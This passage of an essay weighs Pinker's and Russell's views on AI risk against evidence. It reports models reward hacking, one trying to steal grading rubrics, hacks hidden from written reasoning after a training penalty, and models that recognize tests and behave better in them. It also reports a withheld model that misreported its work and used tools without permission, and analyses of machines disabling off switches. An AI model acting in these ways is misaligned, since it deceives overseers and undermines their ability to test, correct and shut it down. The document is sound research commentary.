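The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rejects a premise that Russell and Pinker share, that goals are separate from intelligence. Russell had imagined a superintelligent climate control system that is told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell's reply in The New York Times, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), argues that it is inconsistent to imagine a machine that far exceeds people in general wisdom and social skills yet lacks common sense.

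In her view, human intelligence is a strongly integrated system, hard to separate from emotions, desires and a sense of self, so nobody could simply insert an objective into a generally intelligent machine. The machine's objectives would develop along with its other qualities as it lived among people, and its common sense, values and social judgment would temper how it pursued them. She cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked whether a thinking computer could add fast and answered "perhaps not." People can't use the speed of their neurons to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking machine might likewise have no access to the arithmetic of its circuits.

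Mitchell and Pinker reach similar conclusions from opposite premises, so nobody can consistently use both arguments. Pinker doubts that machines will want power because he thinks wanting is separate from intelligence, while Mitchell thinks values and intelligence can't be separated. Her claim is about how minds develop, so evidence could support or undermine it, and she says she can't prove it.

Russell's reply to Brooks answers only part of this. He showed that a machine could in principle understand people's problems without caring, whereas Mitchell doubts that a generally intelligent one could turn out that way. The philosopher Peter Railton makes a related argument. He cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence that sensitivity to moral features of a situation and sensitivity to its other features depend on each other as they develop. Dung answers that being able to reason well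 about morality is different from wanting to act morally. This is true, but the two could still tend to develop together.

Language models offer a partial test of Mitchell's view, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, the nearest thing so far to the immersion in human culture she had in mind. If she is right, models that understand what people want should usually do it.

### Models that know they are cheating

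Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated measure of success while defeating its purpose, and it doesn't require any understanding. *EvilGenie* (2025) recounts an early case involving GenProg, a program that produces code by a process modeled on evolution. Given the task of sorting a list, and with no understanding of what the programmer meant, GenProg returned an empty list because the test checked only whether the output was in order.

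Language models often have some idea of what the user intended, even when they do something else. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of reward hacking in the leading models of the time. According to *Every Model Cheats* (2026), METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, its general suite of tasks, and in more than 30 percent on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The models also showed awareness that their actions were not what the user intended.

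A small replication helps to separate a model's understanding from its motivation. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, a participant gave OpenAI's o3 a RE-Bench task about optimizing the training of a model. It cheated in all ten runs. The participant then clarified that o3 was not allowed to copy a reference model and had to do the training, but this did not help. When the participant added a warning that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in only three runs out of ten. If o3 had cheated because it misunderstood the task, the clearer instructions should have made a difference. The project tested only one model on one task, another AI model judged what counted as cheating, and the participant called the effect brittle.

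*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports cases in which models acknowledged the rules of a game in their written reasoning, dismissed the legitimate ways of playing it and then broke the rules. A model that cheated once almost always cheated again in the same run, so the cheating was probably not accidental.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) gives a better idea of how common such awareness is. Its researchers planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, collected 681 runs in which agents took them, and had an AI model classify what the agents wrote. In 291 runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. In another 113, about one in six of all the runs, it explicitly questioned whether the method was valid but submitted the result anyway. Only these 113 are clear cases of understanding without compliance, since an agent that presents a shortcut as a success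 may see nothing wrong with it.

Some of the cheating also bears on Müller and Cannon's question about stepping outside a task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode test. Its methods included elaborate attempts to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. Unlike a Go program, which can't look beyond the board, the model looked beyond its task and still pursued the score. Whether the score was its goal in any deeper sense is a separate question about where a model's aims come from.

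The rates vary greatly by model and task. The table also includes results that *Every Model Cheats* and *EvilGenie* report from other tests. In one of these, by Palisade Research, models played chess against a much stronger opponent and could tamper with the game.

| Model | Test | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models of 2025 | HCAST | 0.7% |
| Leading models of 2025 | RE-Bench | Over 30% |
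| GPT-5 | HCAST and RE-Bench | 2.3% |
| o3 | Palisade's chess test | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early MirrorCode tasks | About 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reward Hacking Benchmark | 13.9% |
| Newest Claude models tested | Reward Hacking Benchmark | 0% |

These results count against the strong form of Mitchell's claim, because models that learned from human culture and can describe what a user wants sometimes do something else. The zero in the last row shows that a capable model can also do what people mean. The evidence therefore fits the view that competence and compliance can vary separately, but it does not support the idea that greater competence makes machines disobedient.

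These tests are also weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe, since the harm in them was mostly a false score. The studies count only detected cheating, and how much goes undetected is a further problem. Still, a faked test result is not good evidence that the same model would give people tumors to cure cancer. Similarly, people who pad expense claims know that their employer would object, but very few of them would kill for the money.

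METR's more recent work shows how much an estimate of a model's ability can depend on the definition of success. In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in a post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model can complete with a set probability, such as 50 percent. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR handled the cheating attempts, and METR considered none of the figures reliable. Counting a cheat as a success fits Russell's use of "intelligent", because the model reached the score, whereas Pinker's usage would give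 it credit only for doing what the testers meant.

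## Whether competent engineers would catch the mistake

If intelligence doesn't supply the right goals, people have to supply them and notice when they get one wrong. Pinker trusts them to notice. In the Future of Life Institute conversation, he said that people should "test the living daylights out of any system" before giving it control over anything. Russell also wanted people to test, but he doubted that they could learn enough from tests about a machine more capable than they are, and said that engineers can't yet test ordinary software properly.

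### The Pentium

Russell's example was a computer chip. He told Pinker that Intel had tested the Pentium with billions of multiplications and still missed a fault in the multiplication circuit. The fault, which became public in late 1994, was actually in division. Russell's mistake doesn't hurt his argument, and the details of the real fault support it.

The Pentium divided numbers much as people do long division, one digit of the answer at a time, choosing each digit with the help of a table built into the chip. Five of the table's thousand or so entries held a 0 where they should have held a 2. The chip rarely used those five, so wrong answers were rare, but the worst were wrong in the fourth significant digit. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found the fault while adding up the reciprocals of prime numbers. Intel estimated that it affected one in nine billion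 random divisions, or a typical user once every 27,000 years. IBM made different assumptions about what users do and estimated once every 24 days. Intel eventually offered to replace the chips and took a charge of $475 million.

Testing could miss the fault because, going by Intel's own estimate, a billion random divisions would have had only about an 11 percent chance of hitting it even once. For a 95 percent chance, Intel would have needed about 27 billion. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. So 10,000 faultless test conversations with a chatbot are compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. When OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* in 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If each of them had one conversation a week, that rate would mean 150,000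 failures a week.

Russell pointed out that formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design meets its specification, would have found the Pentium's fault. The specification for division is easy to write because everyone agrees what the right answer is. For a powerful AI, Russell said, people would have to prove that the machine and the world together will develop in ways they are certain to be pleased about. Control theorists can do something like this only for very simple systems. The Pentium was an easy case, with a correct objective and a way to check any single answer, but the tests still missed the fault.

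Pinker could fairly count the Pentium case as a success for engineering. A user found the fault, the company paid for it, and Russell himself said that chip designers are now less resistant to formal verification, partly because of this error.

In the conversation, Pinker instead argued that whatever stops testers from exploring everything a machine might do will also stop the machine from becoming superintelligent, because it faces the same chaotic world. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine could foresee everything. But the machine can do harm if it finds one harmful plan that works, while the tester has to rule out all such plans to declare it safe. Pinker can still reply that the plan has to work on people who will notice and react.

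### LeCun's side of the Facebook story

Russell's closing story on the podcast, about Facebook and clicks, made Yann LeCun look as if he had refuted himself. LeCun comes across better in the written exchange.

The debate began with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Russell and others argued with him in the comments. A LessWrong member copied the comments into a post titled *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

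LeCun wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards, and compared it to building cars without brakes. But he also wrote that there would be mistakes, since early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. He thought people need a way to change objectives quickly when problems appear. He gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app about two years earlier. It had also acted against clickbait and favored posts shared by friends.

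Russell replied that this "makes my point for me", since Facebook had stopped optimizing for clicks because they were "the wrong objective function". He wrote that the platform wasn't very smart but was very powerful, because it connected with billions of people for hours every day. LeCun called the story "unremarkable", arguing that bad side effects emerge in any complex system and people then correct them.

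So Russell attributed his own phrase to LeCun on the podcast. He also left out LeCun's argument, which Pinker also makes, that a wrong objective is an ordinary fault that people find and fix.

Toward the end, LeCun said he thought they might agree that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. He thought they disagreed about the risk that someone would inadvertently build a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence, with a bad objective that was impossible to modify.

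Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, had been summarizing each side for the other. He questioned whether people could keep correcting mistakes. He wrote that mistakes did limited, local damage when only weak agents could make them, but as agents become more powerful, each mistake does more damage and leaves less time to react. He also asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would release a dangerous system out of stupidity or greed. Richard Mallah mentioned the strong pressure to make money from AI before it is safe enough. These two points are a problem for Pinker, who usually defends the competence of engineers in general, because the good sense of other companies might not help if one careless company could do enough damage.

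Facebook's corrections were also less tidy than LeCun suggested. In 2021 the Washington Post reporters Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus described internal documents in *Five points for anger, one for a "like"*. From 2017, Facebook's ranking formula counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes. By 2019 the company's data scientists had confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. The engineers did catch the mistake, but Facebook cut the angry face's weight in stages and reached zero in September 2020, about three years after the formula took effect.

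### What ranking by engagement does

An engagement-based feed orders posts by how likely the user is to click, reply, share or linger. Russell claims that engagement is the wrong objective for these feeds. He also makes the much stronger claim that the systems raised their scores by changing people.

The evidence for the weaker claim is fairly good. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter's algorithm from early 2023. About 800 users saw posts the algorithm had picked for them and posts from the chronological feed, and answered questions about each one. Of the political posts the algorithm picked, 62 percent expressed anger and 46 percent expressed hostility toward the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 percent in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the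 algorithm's choices overall, but they did not prefer its political posts. For politics, then, getting engagement was not the same as giving people what they said they wanted.

It is harder to say what the right objective would have been. When the same researchers reordered the posts by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, but users might have seen fewer posts from the other political side. Removing the algorithm also has drawbacks. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy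 sources.

### Whether the feeds changed their users

Russell relies on mathematical models for his claim that feeds change people to get more clicks. In *What is AI?*, a World Economic Forum interview, he said that nobody outside the companies that run the feeds knows what actually happened, because the companies keep the data to themselves.

A system could get more clicks by changing the user. Suppose a user clicks on 5 percent of varied posts and only 3 percent of angry ones, but after seeing 20 angry posts starts clicking on 10 percent of them. Over 100 posts, a varied feed would get an average of 5 clicks. An angry feed would get an average of 0.6 clicks from the first 20 posts and 8 from the other 80, or 8.6 in all. A system that maximizes total clicks over all 100 posts will therefore choose the angry feed, but one that always picks the post most likely to get the next click will keep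 showing varied posts, because the user is initially more likely to click on those.

Russell's stronger claim depends on which of these systems the platforms were running. A feed that looks only one click ahead may still change people, but only as a side effect. To confirm the claim, researchers would have to show that the feed had a lasting effect on people, that this effect made them easier to predict or more likely to click, and that the system chose the content because it had that effect.

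Experiments have tested only the start of that list, and their results are mixed. In the study by Guess and colleagues, three months without the algorithm made no significant difference to political polarization or other key attitudes. Facebook had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the result might have been different with its normal algorithm. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter. Over ten days, this shifted users' feelings toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The feed's order can therefore affect how people feel, although here the researchers chose it.

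*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing a lasting change. In a seven-week experiment in 2023, users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several issues. Users who switched the other way did not move back, probably because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. Turning off an algorithm may therefore not undo its effects, which makes the Facebook experiment less reassuring.

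None of these studies measured whether people became more predictable, and none showed a system seeking that result. Russell's weaker claim is enough to support his argument about wrong objectives. He would do better to rest the argument on that claim and present the idea that systems change users to make them more predictable as a hypothesis.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

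OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and liked. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

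This machine had several sensible goals, including safety, rather than a single moronic one. The problem was their relative weight, which is the kind of error Russell had in mind when he told Pinker that many goals amount to one ranking.

OpenAI did test the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. The company decided to rely on the good results and released the update despite the testers' concerns. Its release process included no evaluation for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for the model discouraged sycophancy.

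OpenAI's testing failed differently from Intel's. Intel ran too few tests to hit a rare fault in the Pentium, but any test that hit it would have shown a wrong answer. OpenAI's user trial would have had trouble showing the model's fault however long it ran, because people often like being agreed with. The trial measured approval, which the training had just begun to reward more strongly, and a test that uses the same measure as the objective can't show that the measure is wrong.

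OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. It began the rollout on Thursday, 24 April, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the older version, which took about 24 hours. This is a strong example of what LeCun describes, people updating an objective when bad effects emerge. But the public revealed the fault, and the company could go back only because it still had the earlier model and full control over which one people used.

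OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them perfectly. It also said that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps reveal subtler problems. Pinker has said much the same about AI's harms. Although learning from real-world use is a sound way to find flattery, it is poorly suited to failures that are hard to undo.

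### A penalty that hid what it was meant to stop

Engineers can also check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. This has helped catch reward hacking, because models often write that they are about to take a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a mistake at Google that weakened this check. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning.

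The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while words to do with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone who judged by the reasoning alone would have thought the penalty was working. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

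Training penalized certain words and so made them less frequent, which requires no wish to deceive. As in the town planner example, the objective left something out, in this case honesty rather than clean air. But here the engineers also relied on what was left out to check their work.

The accident happened in a small run that was not part of any model Google released. Google's researchers found it, compared the run with another and published the result. Google cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Most of the hacks were still visible at the end of the run. Pinker could reasonably say that this is how a safety culture works.

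Cheng gives another example that is harder to reconcile with that view. An earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could control what it wrote in its reasoning better than any current model can. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet. Engineers can only run tests that someone has thought of, and Russell says that they can likewise only write down goals that someone has thought of.

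### Agents that behave well alone

Companies increasingly run AI models as agents that carry out long tasks autonomously, often in teams. This adds a difficulty, because a team may behave differently than its members do alone.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, reported 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid registered the plans in advance, which guards against picking out favorable results afterward. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection, so punishing offenders publicly may not help much. The cheating also carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

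A company that tested these agents one at a time would have accurately found them nearly honest, but it would have learned little about the team. OpenAI had a similar problem with its update, where each change looked good until the company combined them. Pinker would answer that engineers should test the team as well, and they can. But they can't test every combination of agents, tools and tasks that customers will put together, and some will first occur in use.

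Vaid's agents cheated on tasks in an experiment, so the results show how a fault can spread but not how much damage it would do outside the experiment.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

The best recent example in Pinker's favor came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due to appear in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding agent, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

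In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, in that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

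Pinker predicted more or less this. Engineers tested a powerful system, the tests found faults, and OpenAI gave up a release planned for the following days or weeks. The case also suggests that the company had learned something. In 2025 it overrode its testers' unease about GPT-4o and then promised to let problems such as deception block a release, and seventeen months later deception did block one. LeCun and Pinker both expect institutions to improve in this way, and the case is evidence against the view that commercial pressure always wins.

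Two details support Russell's argument. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but worse at being honest and staying within its instructions. Pinker's remark about bridges suggests that these qualities would improve together. Zeff also called the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. That rarity is good news if most models pass safety checks, but not if companies usually release models despite safety concerns, and the decision alone can't show which explanation is right.

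### Models that recognize a test

All of this reassurance assumes that a machine behaves in use as it did in the test. That is true of a bridge, but it wasn't true of Volkswagen cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model might come to behave similarly without anyone intending it, if training rewards good behavior mostly in situations that look like tests.

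Models can often tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The score was the chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

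Recognizing a test matters for safety only if it changes a model's behavior, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, when they mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test than when they didn't.

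Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 2.5 percent. If a later version recognizes nine tests in ten, they will measure 0.5 percent, a fivefold improvement, even though the model's behavior in real use has not changed. Running more tests of the same kind would only estimate this misleading rate more precisely.

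Testers can respond by building tests from real tasks, looking inside the model for signs that it has recognized a test, or watching what it does after release. Google's report on Gemini 4 has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance within its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so the company at least treats the problem as real. But more capable models are likely to be better at spotting small differences between a test and real work, a problem engineers have not had with cars or table saws.

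### What record would favor each man

The pattern of failures as machines become more capable could help decide between Pinker and Russell. A list of failures that people caught can't do so by itself, because Pinker will point out that people caught them and Russell will point out that they happened. The fact that no AI has yet caused a global catastrophe doesn't help either, because Russell was talking about machines more capable than those of 2020, and he thought people would probably get early warnings even with those.

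| Feature of the record | Would favor Pinker | Would favor Russell | Cases so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people find the fault | Before release, more and more often | After release, even with careful testing | GPT-6.1 Astra before; GPT-4o and the Pentium after |
| How long correction takes | Days, or no longer as systems grow | Years, or too long to prevent harm | About five days for GPT-4o; three years for Facebook's angry face |
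| Whether the correction lasts | The same kind of fault stops recurring | The new objective fails in its turn | Facebook replaced clicks and time spent, then had trouble with reactions |
| Size of the harm | Steady or falling as capability rises | Rising with capability | Mostly modest or hard to measure |
| Whether tests predict behavior in use | Yes, including for the most capable models | Less and less | Doubtful where models recognize tests |

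So far, the cases fit both Pinker's account of how engineers respond and Russell's account of why things go wrong. Competent people, working with many goals and plenty of tests, put wrong objectives into systems that hundreds of millions of people used, then discovered the mistakes and changed the objectives. Reward hacking is the clearest example of a recurring fault. METR found it in the leading models of 2025 and again in those of 2026, after every major developer knew about it. The record favors Pinker on the size of the harm, but mainly because the systems had limited abilities and their makers could still switch to another version.

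The record also includes only the failures that someone noticed, a bias that neither Russell nor Pinker can remove. If detection gets worse, the record will show fewer failures even if just as many occur.

The falling accident rates Pinker cites come from millions of similar cars and factories, so last year's accidents are a good guide to next year's. The rule of thumb about *n* trials without a failure also holds only if the next trial is like the earlier ones. A new model that can do things its predecessor couldn't is in some ways a different machine, so the old model's lack of failures is weaker evidence that the new one is safe.

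## Whether a machine would seek survival and resources without a will to dominate

Pinker trusts people to correct machines that go wrong, which assumes that they will keep control of them, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic update. Russell agrees that a very capable machine with a fixed objective would have no will to dominate anyone, but he doubts that people would keep control of it. He therefore has to explain why a machine with a harmless task would try to stop someone from switching it off.

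Russell's explanation relies on instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve some other goal. For example, a driver stops for gas in order to reach a destination. Russell thinks staying switched on could be an instrumental goal for a machine.

### Coffee and the off switch

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that even a robot that is completely indifferent between life and death must avoid death if death would stop it from achieving its goal, as *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) summarizes it. He expected machines to acquire resources, improve themselves and protect their current goals for the same kind of reason. Money and computing power help with many tasks, and a machine whose goal someone replaces will stop working toward the old one.

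Russell argues that a machine would seek survival even without a will to dominate, because you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In his 2014 comment for Edge, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, he wrote that a capable system will prefer to continue existing and to acquire resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task."

Suppose a robot scores 10 points if it delivers the coffee and nothing if it doesn't, and there is a 1 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 9.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 10 if it can disable the switch without losing points, so it disables the switch. It does this even though its objective gives no value to survival and contains nothing about the person.

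By the same arithmetic, if disabling the switch took time worth 0.2 points, the robot would end up with 9.8 and would do better to leave the switch alone. On a short errand, the incentive to resist can be so small that almost any drawback outweighs it. But a machine that expects to earn 10 points a day for a thousand days stands to lose 100 points, on average, from a 1 percent chance that someone switches it off at the start. Losing 0.2 points to disable the switch would not deter it. A more capable machine might also find easier ways to protect itself.

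### The phone and the bee

Pinker called this argument fallacious in the Future of Life Institute conversation. In his summary, an intelligent system would have to maximize its own survival "at all costs", because it can't achieve a goal if it doesn't exist. He gave two counterexamples. His iPhone takes no steps to stop him from dropping it into a toilet or letting its battery run out. A bee that stings someone loses its barbed stinger and dies, because evolution has programmed it to protect the colony rather than itself.

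These examples refute the claim that every complex system protects itself. Russell came close to making that claim in a Vanity Fair interview, when he said that if you give a machine "any goal whatsoever, it has a reason to preserve its own existence". This is too strong, because a machine whose only goal is to erase itself has no such reason, and neither does one that has finished its work.

The phone is weak evidence about Omohundro's machines, because it doesn't choose what to do by comparing possible futures, so it has no plan that a fall into the toilet would interrupt. Pinker added that someone could program a phone to whine and cry as its power ran low, but that nobody would buy it. This is a good answer to the fear that engineers will install a survival instinct, but Omohundro's argument is about machines built without one.

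The bee is a better example because its behavior does serve a goal, defending the colony. But an agent that values survival only as a means should give it up whenever dying serves its goal better, as the bee does. The bee is therefore a counterexample to the words "at all costs", but it fits the rest of the argument quite well. A stronger counterexample would be a bee that let someone stop it from defending the colony.

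A Go program would have been a better example for Pinker than either of the two he gave, since it plans many moves ahead but only on the board. Omohundro's argument therefore applies to a narrower class than "intelligent systems". It applies to machines that plan in the real world, have a model of that world that includes the ways people could stop them, and still have something left to achieve. Pinker's two examples don't weaken the argument about such machines.

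Russell, citing Omohundro, answered that a superoptimizer with any finite list of goals will try to maximize its computing power and whatever other resources help it achieve them. He thought extra rules, such as a ban on spending money, would not change this.

### The 2019 exchange

Russell had already argued with LeCun and Zador about a coffee-fetching agent in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the Facebook thread that also contains the dispute over clicks. He described a toy Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. The agent is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching it off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button. Russell wrote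 that the agent needs no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct to do this.

LeCun replied that once the robot has brought the coffee, it no longer has a reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off. He is right, and this limits Russell's claim to unfinished tasks. His reply is less reassuring for an objective that never ends, such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, an example given by another participant, Elliot Olds.

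LeCun's plan to update faulty objectives assumes that the machine would let people do so, which is the point in dispute. His other suggestions did not depend on the machine's cooperation. He wrote that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person. He also argued that a second machine, designed only to neutralize the first, would win if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones. Bengio read Russell as worrying that this second machine would be armed and could have the wrong objective.

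Zador asked why switching off the human would be the robot's best solution. He argued that killing people is risky because they retaliate, and that a robot powerful enough not to fear them could protect itself in countless other ways, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its switch. He compared Russell's solution to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and –638, which is correct but not a natural answer.

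Russell answered that he had only described the best plan in the model he had defined. He added that he also wanted to avoid a robot that nobody could ever switch off. Zador had given good reasons to doubt that a machine would kill people to protect itself, but with his force field example he conceded that it might have a reason to stop them from switching it off. Losing control in that way would matter even if nobody was immediately harmed.

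LeCun also thought that instrumental goals drive behavior much more weakly than built-in ones, since otherwise it would be hard to explain why non-social animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate others. The example is evidence against the idea that every intelligent creature ends up seeking dominance. But orangutans do defend themselves, and a machine that calculates expected scores weights an instrumental goal by how much it contributes to the final goal. That contribution was 0.1 points in the coffee example and 100 in the thousand-day task.

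Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of fixing wrong objectives, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk if all of humanity was at stake. Alexander Turner, who has written an influential mathematical paper on the subject, thought the participants had missed the real question. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, written under his online name TurnTrout, he argued that they should have specified an environment and a set of beliefs about the machine's likely objective, then debated how probable it was that seeking power would be the best course. Russell's toy model shows that it can be the best course, but not how often it is.

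### The off-switch game

Russell's solution is a machine that is unsure what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who include Russell, tested the idea with a simple game. A robot considering an action can switch itself off, announce its plan and wait, or act without giving a person the chance to object. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot's objective is to benefit the person, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to her.

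*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) repeats an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*, in which a robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from –40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice will approve, which makes the booking worth 30 on average, and a 40 percent chance that she will refuse, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or 18.

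The gain of 8 comes from Alice preventing bad bookings. A booking has a 40 percent chance of being bad for her, and a bad one would leave her 20 worse off on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, the robot never does worse by deferring to her, and does better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

A robot that is certain of the value gains nothing by asking. If Rob knows the booking is worth 10, asking a perfectly reliable Alice is also worth 10. If she might refuse by mistake, asking is worth less. The table compares the choices for three sets of beliefs, and its last column covers the case where Alice gives the wrong answer 5 percent of the time.

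| What Rob believes the booking is worth | Book without asking | Ask a reliable Alice | Ask an Alice who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Anything from –40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 16.7 |
| Anything from –10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 38.45 |

The robot has the strongest reason to defer when it is very unsure and the person is reliable. In the middle row, Alice could be wrong up to about 31 percent of the time before Rob would do better by ignoring her. In the bottom row, Rob is already 90 percent sure that the booking is good, so even a small error rate removes the reason to ask.

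Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a machine is sometimes right to refuse to defer to a person. They imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car can determine what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

Their result rests on several assumptions:

- The robot's objective is the person's benefit. If its objective is coffee, the person's refusal tells it nothing about whether coffee is worth having.
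- The robot treats the person's decision as evidence. If it treats the off switch as a random event, like a lightning strike, it has no reason to wait for her.
- The person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.
- There is only one decision. The game does not cover a long series of choices in which the robot could slowly become more certain.

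Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible either. A robot that has no information about what the person wants can't pick out useful plans to propose, and this becomes a bigger problem as the number of possible plans grows. The robot needs to be about as uncertain as the evidence warrants. A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and described the original paper's assumptions about both as typically unrealistic.

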